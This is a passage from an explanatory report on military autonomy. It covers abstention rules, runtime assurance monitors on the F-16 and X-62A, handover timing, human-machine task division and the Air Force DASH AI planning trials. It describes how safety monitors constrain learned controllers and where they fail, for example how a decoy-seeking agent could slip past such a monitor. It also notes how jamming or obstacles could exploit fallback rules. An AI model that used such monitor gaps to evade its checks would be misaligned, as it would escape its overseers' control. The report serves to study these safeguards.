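Abstaining suits an image classifier, because an unlabelled picture does no harm by itself and an analyst can look at it later. Vehicles need a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour for when they can't continue normally. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that ground vehicles and aircraft that land vertically can come to rest somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback is to keep circling in clear airspace.

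Whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. A supply truck that stops for every unfamiliar object is safe on a test track but an easy target on a road under fire. An enemy who learns this rule could stop a convoy by leaving a tarpaulin on the road.

A munition has the fewest options. A missile seconds from impact can't stop, return or wait for advice. It can continue to the target a person selected, or break off and hit ground the operator chose beforehand as harmless. Breaking off is probably better when the seeker's image no longer matches the target and the missile can still reach the harmless ground. A loitering munition, which circles before it attacks, can also keep circling until its fuel or battery runs out.

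### When to abstain

Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs c, which covers the delay and the analyst's time. If the classifier's highest probability is p, and p really is its chance of being right, then:

- expected cost of answering = 1 × (1 − p)
- cost of abstaining = c

The expected loss is 1 − p for answering and c for abstaining, so the classifier should abstain when p < 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The classifier gives a "truck" label at p = 0.85, where the expected loss for answering is 0.15, and abstains at p = 0.75, where it is 0.25. The points rule for language models is equivalent. A penalty of nine points for a wrong answer corresponds to c = 0.1, and both put the threshold at 90%.

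Military errors seldom all cost the same. Let p now be the probability that a vehicle is a tank, and suppose that calling a bus a tank costs 1, missing a tank costs 0.1 and abstaining costs 0.05:

- answering "tank" costs 1 − p on average, which beats abstaining when p is above 0.95
- answering "not a tank" costs 0.1 × p on average, which beats abstaining when p is below 0.5

Between 0.5 and 0.95, the classifier should abstain.

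All of this assumes that p is accurate. The experimental Air Force targeting program from 2021 had a confidence of 90% but was right only about 25% of the time. With c = 0.2 and that confidence on every image, it would never have abstained. On 100 such images, its wrong answers would have incurred a total penalty of about 75, compared with 20 for abstaining on all of them. The problem is worse when a classifier with only the labels "truck" and "tank" is shown a bicycle, because its chance of being correct is zero whatever p is.

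The rule therefore works on familiar images that are hard to classify, but tends to fail on unfamiliar ones that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Designers can also have the classifier abstain when a detector flags the input. This helps with very unusual inputs, but the benchmark detectors described earlier often missed more than half of the unfamiliar objects that resembled the training classes.

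### Learning to defer

The abstention rule ignores who receives the case afterwards, and that person may do no better than the machine. In learning to defer, which researchers have developed since about 2018, the system also models when the human would do better. Developers train it on examples that record both the correct label and the label a person gave. For a new picture x, the software estimates m(x), the chance that the machine is right, and e(x), the chance that the operator is right. If an error costs 1 and the operator's time costs k, it defers when:

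- e(x) − m(x) > k

The invented figures below compare this with the fixed 80% limit, taking k as 0.05.

| Picture | Machine right | Operator right | Fixed 80% limit | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 95% | 97% | machine | machine |
| Two similar types of tank | 85% | 95% | machine | operator |
| Tank under a net | 70% | 90% | operator | operator |
| Tank in fog | 60% | 55% | operator | machine |

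In fog, the deferral rule leaves the case with the machine because the operator would be slightly less accurate. A label that is right 60% of the time is still a poor basis for an attack, so the system should be able to withhold the label until it receives a better picture.

The main difficulty is getting data on human accuracy. Project Maven, for example, has no public human score for tanks in snow, where comparing human and machine would matter most. A rested analyst with a minute to look will also be more accurate than a tired one with three seconds, and a single e(x) doesn't capture that difference. On an unfamiliar input, the software has to extrapolate its estimates of both human and machine accuracy from old examples, so it may pass the picture to someone who has never seen such an object either.

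### Runtime assurance

Both abstention and deferral need a good estimate of how likely the model is to be right. Runtime assurance avoids this by watching the vehicle's physical state, such as its height and speed. It has four parts:

- An untrusted primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
- A monitor calculates whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying out that command.
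- A trusted backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, holds a recovery manoeuvre ready.
- A switch passes on the proposed command if recovery would still be possible, and otherwise gives control to the backup.

The switching condition has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule yet but can no longer avoid the wall. For a vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking a:

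- recovery is possible when v² ≤ 2 × a × d

A vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop before an obstacle 40 metres away only if it is travelling at 20 metres per second or less. At 25 metres per second it needs 62.5 metres, so no backup can stop it in time.

An aircraft's movements are too complicated for such a short formula. Its monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position repeatedly during the flight. It checks that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a pattern the aircraft can fly indefinitely, such as a circle. A longer simulation lets the primary controller range further, but it also gives small errors in the model of the aircraft more time to grow.

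Designers also choose when the backup returns control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger passes, which can make control switch back and forth. A latched system leaves the backup in control until a set condition is met, such as a person's approval.

The backup doesn't have to be able to carry out the mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller supplies the performance but has authority only while the monitor's conditions hold. Engineers also don't have to verify the monitor and backup again each time the learned controller changes, which is a large advantage for a team that retrains its model every week.

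The guarantee depends on correct measurements and an adequate model of the vehicle, and it covers only dangers that engineers can write as limits. Runtime assurance can keep a drone above a minimum height, but it can't correct the drone's target label, because nobody has a formula for "this is a school bus". Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, which makes an independent check hard to build. If a neural network gives the monitor the wrong distance to an obstacle, the monitor will use that distance in its braking formula.

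### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known runtime assurance system in military aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. The software predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain or the buffer, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training.

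In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed orders to recover as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is strong evidence for the system, because an unconscious pilot could not have made the recovery.

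The system's designers required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It stays off during landing and aerial refuelling. It also stays off when a component it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

To decide when the system should step in, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery at the last moment they found comfortable. They measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would have scraped the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system starts a recovery with less time than that left, it doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would normally have acted already. One pilot in a later study thought that a single false pull-up would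 probably make pilots switch the system off. Pilots are allowed to switch it off, and they can also choose smaller buffers for low flying.

The software compares the flight path with a terrain map, so it can't check the path against an obstacle the map doesn't show, such as a new radio mast.

### AI at the controls of the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. According to The Air Current, it has a system from the 1990s called "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The school left this system unchanged when it let AI fly the aircraft in late 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every AI flight test had been "low risk",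 meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

The first flights pitted the AI against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the AI flew practice dogfights against F-16s flown by humans. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*) that the simulations used to train the AI had no rule against overstressing the airframe. The team added one before the live flights.

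The lack of manual takeovers is encouraging, but neither account gives the number of automatic trips. The AI may have stayed within the limits by itself, or the trips may have stopped it before a pilot needed to.

Safety trips are abrupt, and each one ends the test. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a gentler first layer of protection for a hypothetical flight in which a neural network joins a formation. A filter would change each command only as much as needed to prevent a collision or a boundary crossing. The safety trips would be the second layer and the safety pilot the last.

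A filter of a related kind flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the pilot's command with that of a backup controller designed to make a level turn:

- command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command
- λ = exp(−β × h), for h of zero or more

Here h is the smallest safety margin that the software predicts along the backup's path, and β sets how sharply the filter intervenes. When β × h is 3, the backup has 5% of the control. Its share rises to 37% when β × h is 1 and to 100% when it is 0.

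The filter supervised a human pilot, not an AI, over 14 test points. The pilot deliberately tried to break through a height floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary on the map. This was a harder test than a well-behaved AI would have given, and the aircraft stayed inside all three limits. The g-force exceeded its 4g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software modeled. The aircraft also bobbed gently near the height limits as control shifted between pilot and filter. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the filter had no rule to prevent.

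By May 2025, the X-62A tests had still not used real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Later tests have filled part of that gap:

- In autumn 2025 at least five AI agents flew about half a dozen flights in which they dodged simulated missiles. Their developers had trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real flight would fall somewhere within the range. Aerospace America reports that they mostly flew the expected manoeuvres. Once, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose over, which left the crew floating out of their seats.
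- In April 2026 agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept real aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts in eight flights.
- A parallel programme that month tried improved rules for keeping an AI within limits set by its users. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no figures for how well they worked.
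- By July 2026 the Air Force had begun autonomy tests on other modified F-16s, as Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reported.

The left turn shows that a monitor of this kind allows strange manoeuvres by the AI as long as the aircraft stays inside its limits. This is a weakness now that the agents act on sensor data, because an agent that mistook a decoy for its target could fly towards it smoothly and never cause a safety trip.

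### Handing over to a person

Handing control to a person takes time, which a designer can set out as a budget:

- time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time until recovery becomes impossible

Suppose a ground vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to brake. If its software calls a remote operator who takes five seconds to respond, the vehicle covers another 100 metres before it starts braking, so the software has to call at least 140 metres before the obstacle. Radio delay adds to this distance twice, because the video has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back.

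People's response times also vary widely. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. At 20 metres per second, the car would travel between 38 and 514 metres in that time. Drivers in an emergency would probably react faster than the slowest of these, but they could take the wheel without understanding what is ahead. A system designed around the average response time would give many drivers too little time.

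The 2016 dive shows how the time for a human response can run out at the last step, taking action. The instructor had noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do by 12,500 feet. The aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so about four seconds separated the first call from the third. But the instructor could act only by radio, and the only person at the controls was unconscious.

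There was even less time in the 2023 dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Gray said that after a safety trip "you have to almost take a breath", because the situation still looks bad at first. The X-62A allows for this by steadying itself before the pilot takes over. In other vehicles, the backup could likewise make the situation safe first, and the operator could then take as long as necessary to understand it.

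### When no operator is free or reachable

When a machine abstains, someone has to deal with the cases it hands back. The detector in the earlier example raised 590 alarms for 10,000 images, most of them false. An analyst who needs ten seconds per alarm can check 360 an hour. If 10,000 images arrive every hour, a single analyst will leave 230 alarms unchecked in the first hour and have a backlog of 1,840 after eight hours.

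The system then needs a default for the unchecked images, and that default determines the outcome. Abstaining amounts to answering "no target" if the software treats them as harmless, and changes nothing if it uses the classifier's label anyway. A long queue also raises c in the abstention rule, because each referral means a long wait. Once c reaches 0.5, a classifier with two labels never abstains, since its highest probability can't fall below 0.5. A system that followed this rule would make the most decisions without human review when its operators were busiest. For choosing targets, a safer default is to hold fire until someone has looked. That default is much less safe for a ship's defences against an incoming missile, where waiting can be the most dangerous choice.

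Jamming can cut the operator off from the machine, and it is most likely near the enemy, where unfamiliar inputs are also common. A classifier on a drone can store images it cannot classify confidently until the link returns. A vehicle or aircraft needs a lost-link plan before it sets out, for example to wait two minutes, climb to regain the signal and then go home. A longer wait makes it harder for an enemy to turn drones back by jamming them, but it also leaves the machine unsupervised for longer.

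A common approach for munitions is to have a person approve the attack before the link fails, as with most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones. The software can then finish the attack without a link, but nobody can call it off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. US policy sets requirements for weapons that lose contact.

Jamming often affects satellite navigation too, and a drone that doesn't know where it is can't fall back on flying home by satellite or staying inside a boundary on a map. If an enemy sends false satellite signals, the monitor may calculate that the drone is inside the boundary when it has already crossed it. Navigating by camera doesn't depend on radio signals, but software that matches features on the ground can fail over snow or open water, where there may be little to recognise.

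## Dividing work between people and machines

Fallbacks and handovers determine who acts after something goes wrong. Designers have to divide the rest of the work earlier, usually before anyone knows what situations the team will face, so an unexpected input can leave a job with whichever is worse at it, the person or the machine.

### Lists of what each does better

The oldest method uses a two-column list of what people and machines each do better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published such a list in 1951, writing about air traffic control. The human column included improvising, judgement and long-term memory. The machine column included speed, force, repetitive work and computation. A designer splits a job into tasks and gives each one to the side that the list says is better at it.

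Lists of which tasks suit people and which suit machines go out of date. In 2022 the National Academies committee assigned memory to machines and "key decision making, adaptive planning" to people. Three years later, in US Air Force experiments, software drafted plans far faster than military staff did.

A list also presents each task as independent. If it assigns labelling to a classifier and the decision to attack to a pilot, the pilot's decision depends on a label that the pilot may have no way to check. The committee similarly argued that good team design has to cover how the members depend on one another as well as who does what.

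The US Air Force has a much more detailed version of the list. Its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, which means directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes the model's origins. Brown's *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war* reports that Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, says it helps to identify which tasks suit machines and which need people. Splitting the work this finely makes it easy to build and test software for one decision at a time. But Zall wants the finished software to run "behind the glass", mostly unseen by the operator, which keeps the screen simple but also hides the step at which a mistake was introduced.

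### Levels of automation

Instead of giving a task wholly to one side, a designer can choose how much of it to automate. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978, for undersea robots. These are some of the levels in a later and widely used version:

- Level 1: the person does everything.
- Level 4: the computer suggests one option.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
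- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
- Level 10: the computer decides and acts, ignoring the person.

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split each job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. For example, a drone could point its camera without help but only suggest targets. *Designing by Degree* applied a similar scheme to an uncrewed naval vessel and asked experts to compare three designs. The experts thought a mix of levels suited operations, regulations and current technology better than one level throughout. This result is expert opinion, and the study did not measure how well crews would perform.

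The level of automation matters most when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse at coping with failures. This harm was most likely when the machine chose the action as well as analysing information. A designer who expects many unfamiliar inputs has a good reason to limit the machine to analysis, if the operator has time to decide and act.

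The common phrases about loops don't correspond neatly to these levels, and two officers could use the same phrase but expect quite different machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments described below, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human "on the loop" receives prioritised recommendations and makes the final decisions. In the usual reading of the US weapons directive, that person is still "in the loop".

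### Who can do, support or check each step

Interdependence analysis starts from the links between tasks. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set it out in *Coactive Design* (2014). For each step, the analyst records who could do it and how reliably, then whether anyone else could help. The help may be essential, or may only make the step faster or more reliable. Here is a simplified version for an invented case, in which a fighter pilot sends a drone to look for a missile launcher:

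| Step | Drone | Pilot | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the search route | can do it alone | can improve the route | a command to change the route |
| Find possible vehicles | can do it, but misses some | can check a few pictures | pictures sent to the cockpit |
| Notice an unfamiliar object | unreliable | can check, given the picture | the detector's flag beside the picture |
| Identify a vehicle under a net | unreliable | can often do it with a second view | a command to look from another side |
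| Approve an attack | not allowed | must do it | time to decide and a way to cancel |

The analysis shows that the pilot could catch some of the drone's mistakes in finding possible vehicles, but only if the drone sends pictures. A two-column list would only have assigned the task to the drone. If one side is unreliable at a step and nobody else can help, the designers know that the team can't do that step safely.

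The entries are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. A rating of "Can do it, but misses some" may be accurate in the desert but far too generous in snow. Helping the drone also takes attention, and a pilot who is dodging a missile can't check pictures. Designers therefore need a second table for that situation, and the drone needs a way to determine which table applies.

### A pilot directing uncrewed aircraft

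The US Air Force is developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, under a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In October 2025 a pilot in an F-22 fighter used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone over Nevada, in a demonstration by General Atomics and other companies. A tablet can carry commands, but the pilot needs more than that. Johnson and colleagues set three requirements for machines that share a task with people:

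- **Observability:** each side can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of what it knows about the task.
- **Predictability:** each side acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each side can influence what the other does.

Suppose the drone crosses a ridge and its detector flags a vehicle as unfamiliar, so the drone stops searching and circles. With good observability, the cockpit display shows the picture, the flag and the remaining fuel. If the display showed only a moving aircraft symbol, the pilot would probably assume the drone was still searching.

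To keep the fighter clear of the drone, the pilot also needs to know that the drone will circle at a set height. The X-62A agent's odd left turn broke no safety limit, but a pilot flying beside the aircraft would have struggled to predict the turn. Directability lets the pilot order a second look from the east or send the drone home.

These properties can conflict with one another and with the mission. Constant reports from four drones would clutter the display, and the drones' radio signals could give away their position. An enemy can also learn from predictable behaviour and wait where the drone always circles.

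The National Academies describe an experiment in which a software agent and two people controlled a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English, but it didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to keep asking, which delayed their work on targets. The people then adapted to the agent's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. Testing only the agent's messages would not have revealed this. The same research found that an agent that coordinated well could coach the people by example.

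### Changing the division during a mission

A division of work that suits a quiet patrol may not suit an attack. With adaptable automation, the operator can change the division, for instance by switching on automatic labelling. Some systems make this quicker with a "playbook", from which the operator chooses a prepared play, such as "search this valley". The software then works out the details.

With adaptive automation, the system makes the change. It needs a trigger, which can be:

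- an event, such as a missile warning
- a drop in the operator's performance
- a physical sign of strain, such as heart rate or brain activity
- an estimate of workload from the number of open tasks
- a set time

Adaptive automation can work well. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) had people supervise simulated air and ground vehicles while identifying targets, planning routes, answering messages and watching for changes on a map. Automatic target recognition ran all the time in one condition, and in another came on only when a person's detection of map changes fell below a threshold. Compared with manual control, both conditions lowered workload and helped people notice more changes, with larger gains on both measures in the adaptive condition.

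Adaptable automation requires operators to change the settings when they are busiest, and the change may not do what they expect. In July 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco believing that the autothrottle would hold their speed, but one pilot's earlier inputs had put it in a mode that did not. The aircraft slowed and struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

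Adaptive automation can confuse operators because it reassigns tasks without any action on their part. Suppose the software takes over labelling pictures when the operator falls behind and hands the job back when they catch up. If the operator doesn't notice that the job is theirs again, nobody labels the pictures. If the threshold for switching is close to the operator's normal performance, the job may also pass back and forth every few seconds. The software could ask the operator before each change, but answering takes attention when they already have little to spare.

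Unfamiliar inputs make the trigger harder to choose. A strange vehicle slows the operator down, so a trigger based on the operator's speed passes the picture to the classifier, which may not have been trained on such vehicles. A safer trigger would also check the detector and, if it flags the picture, leave the picture with the operator or set it aside.

### One operator, several vehicles

Armed forces would like one person to supervise many vehicles. A simple formula by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimates the limit:

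- maximum number of vehicles = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. If each drone works for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle at most 4/1 + 1 = 5 drones.

Each drone in the example takes 20% of the operator's time, so five would take all of it, which is too much. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, their situation awareness and three measures of performance were significantly worse. The results suggested that performance declines once people are busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones (60%) would stay below that threshold, and four (80%) would exceed it.

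If the drones enter unfamiliar terrain and need help after one minute instead of four, each takes half of the operator's time, and the operator can handle only one without exceeding the threshold. The formula also assumes that requests are spread out. Drones that fly into the same fog will probably all need help at once, and the last of five would wait four minutes.

An operator can supervise a much larger group by commanding it as a whole and letting the vehicles steer themselves. Adams and colleagues (2023) measured the workload of a commander who supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots in a DARPA field exercise. The estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. Neither study establishes a safe number for other systems, because that number depends on how often the vehicles need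 help. An operator who has to inspect every target picture could supervise far fewer than 100 vehicles.

### The DASH experiments

The best-known public statistics on dividing military planning work come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, companies and a military team write software for one or more decisions in the Transformational Model, and battle managers work beside them to try it out. A May 2026 round, called MASH, linked three decisions.

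| Round | Decision | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | what can be done about an object, and what is permitted | decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | which weapon suits a target | answers in under ten seconds; 30 times more options |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | full courses of action | best tool 97% valid in under a minute; people 48% in about 19 minutes |
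| MASH, May 2026 | all three in sequence | early trends only |
| DASH, July 2026 | actions against targets and courses of action | no speed or accuracy figures |

Most of the official accounts are by Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the wing that includes the squadron hosting the tests. They are announcements, with no data or methods section.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the clearest description of a comparison. In DASH-1, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then handled similar scenarios with the new software. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold increase in speed. The software made errors about as often as people did.

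### Speed and errors in DASH-2

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The reported gains in speed vary widely. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted this to a 400-fold difference in plans per second. Ohlund put the speed-up at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude and Ohlund were probably measuring different things, and no published definition establishes which figure to use.

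Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An error like this is harder to spot than an absurd one, because the reader has to know how the sensor works. DefenseScoop reported that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. Even so, officials said the software's error rate was about the same as people's. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force believed a single fix would have raised this to over 90%.

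Checking takes up much of the time saved. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole task takes a little over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the people who wrote three plans themselves. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, there would be about 300 per problem, and at 70% validity about 90 of those would be flawed. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read all 300. Commanders therefore most need to know how often the top-ranked solution was valid, but the Air Force hasn't published that.

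### How DASH-3 compared people with software

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British operators and the software tackled the same sorts of problem, from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself and hasn't published the criteria, the number of plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

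A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance unless there were very few plans. The Air Force's choice of people and tools to compare is a more serious problem. The 97% is the best tool's score, and the other tools' scores are unpublished. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one had only two years' training.

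People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The result is good evidence that software with well-prepared data can beat rushed staff on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about experienced staff doing work they know.

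The problems were also new to the software in that nobody had trained it in joint operations, but the briefing supplied the facts it needed. A harder test would leave an enemy weapon out of the spreadsheet, or include a false report, and check whether the software detected the omission or error. The public accounts describe no such test. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which is plausible for tools working from a fixed set of checked facts.

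Most of the test didn't include weather. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. A high score under these conditions doesn't show that the developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described after DASH-2, when software failed to account for the cloud.

The headline figures also compare software with people, although the experiment was about teaming. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The headline figures do not include the share of plans that were valid after officers had worked on them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of the 13 battle management decisions.

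### The 2026 rounds

MASH linked three decisions, so that one company's output became another's input. Errors can add up in such a chain. If each step is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent:

- three steps: 0.97³ ≈ 91% of results have no error
- thirteen steps: 0.97¹³ ≈ 67%

A person could catch some errors between steps, but the process would lose some of its speed. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they finished five or six. By then, the crew also had a week's practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) that data analysis was continuing and that early trends matched the previous rounds.

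The July 2026 round came closer to testing responses to unexpected inputs, because the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) reports that researchers also analysed operators' workload, but it omits how many plans broke the new rules and how quickly the software adjusted. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which will make it even harder to judge whether a plan is "valid".

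### Responsibility and the word "teammate"

Air Force officers call the DASH software a "digital teammate", although it mostly takes in data and returns ranked options. The National Academies committee defends treating AI as a teammate because team members can redistribute work when one is overloaded and make up for one another's weaknesses. It also argues that designers who think of AI this way will plan for communication and coordination as well as the task. In its view, a teammate need not resemble a human, and the people can stay in charge.

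Critics answer that the word "teammate" misdescribes a tool. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, reports their complaint that the word plays down what people contribute, including responsibility. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also thinks it encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently. Others fear that people will lose control of their machine teammates. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) replies that members of human teams don't have equal authority either.

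In a 2023 review of the National Academies report, Ryan Quandt raises a different objection, that the report never explains what a team needs beyond people and machines interacting. Someone who follows instructions at a workstation without knowing the goal may contribute to it but isn't a member of a team. By that standard, much of the DASH software isn't a team member either. Interdependence analysis avoids this problem because who can check a step doesn't depend on whether the machine is called a teammate.

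*AI, Trust, and Teaming* acknowledges that AI systems are not agents, but argues that soldiers should view them as agents they work with, while staying in charge and answering for the outcome. This is demanding for soldiers, who have to treat the machine as a partner while remembering that it can't share the blame.

Experiments suggest that people may blame the human anyway. Across four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) examined judgements of a morally serious mistake for which responsibility was shared and unclear. Participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another human, even if they imagined themselves in that role. This is evidence against the fear that operators will be able to blame the machine. But the studies did not test whether calling the AI a "teammate" rather than a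 "tool" affects blame, and judging an imagined mistake is very different from conducting a military inquiry. Such judgements could also be unfair to an operator who approved a plan within seconds and could not see that the software had ignored the cloud.

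## What explanations operators need and what the methods provide

An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output. An officer checking one of the DASH plans could have caught the error about the cloud more easily if the screen had listed the factors behind the plan, because weather would have been missing from the list. Engineers can generate explanations in several ways, but most of these methods produce them just as easily for wrong answers as for correct ones, and the explanations can look just as convincing.

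### Who needs an explanation, and when

Suppose a drone labels a vehicle under a net "tank", a pilot approves an attack, and the vehicle turns out to be a bus. Four people need to understand that label, at different times:

| Person | Time available | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | seconds | whether to accept this label, and what the drone will do next |
| Commander | hours, before the mission | where the classifier works, how often it fails there, and what a failure would cost |
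| Tester | weeks | what in the picture drives the labels, and whether that will hold in a new place |
| Investigator | months, after the attack | what the drone recorded, what the pilot's screen showed, and who did what |

If the developers have retrained the model since the attack, an explanation computed from the new version describes a different model from the one the drone used, so the investigator needs the drone to have stored the picture, the model's version and whatever appeared on the pilot's screen. Somebody also has to open an investigation, which is unlikely if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Brookings gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one, which also happens to contain enemy fighters. The strike looks like a success, so the operators may never learn of the mistake.

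The National Academies distinguish "display transparency", a real-time view of what the system is doing, from "explainability", which looks back at the reasons for an action. Their committee expected people under time pressure to decide mainly from the display. Explanations would mostly improve the operator's mental model (their idea of how the machine behaves) in time for the next mission. Some researchers think even the display is too demanding for a busy operator, who would have to gain an understanding of the system in training and debriefings.

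### Models simple enough to read

The most direct approach is to use a model that a person can follow. Imagine a planning tool that scores each route with one formula and picks the lowest cost:

- cost = travel time in minutes + 10 × risk

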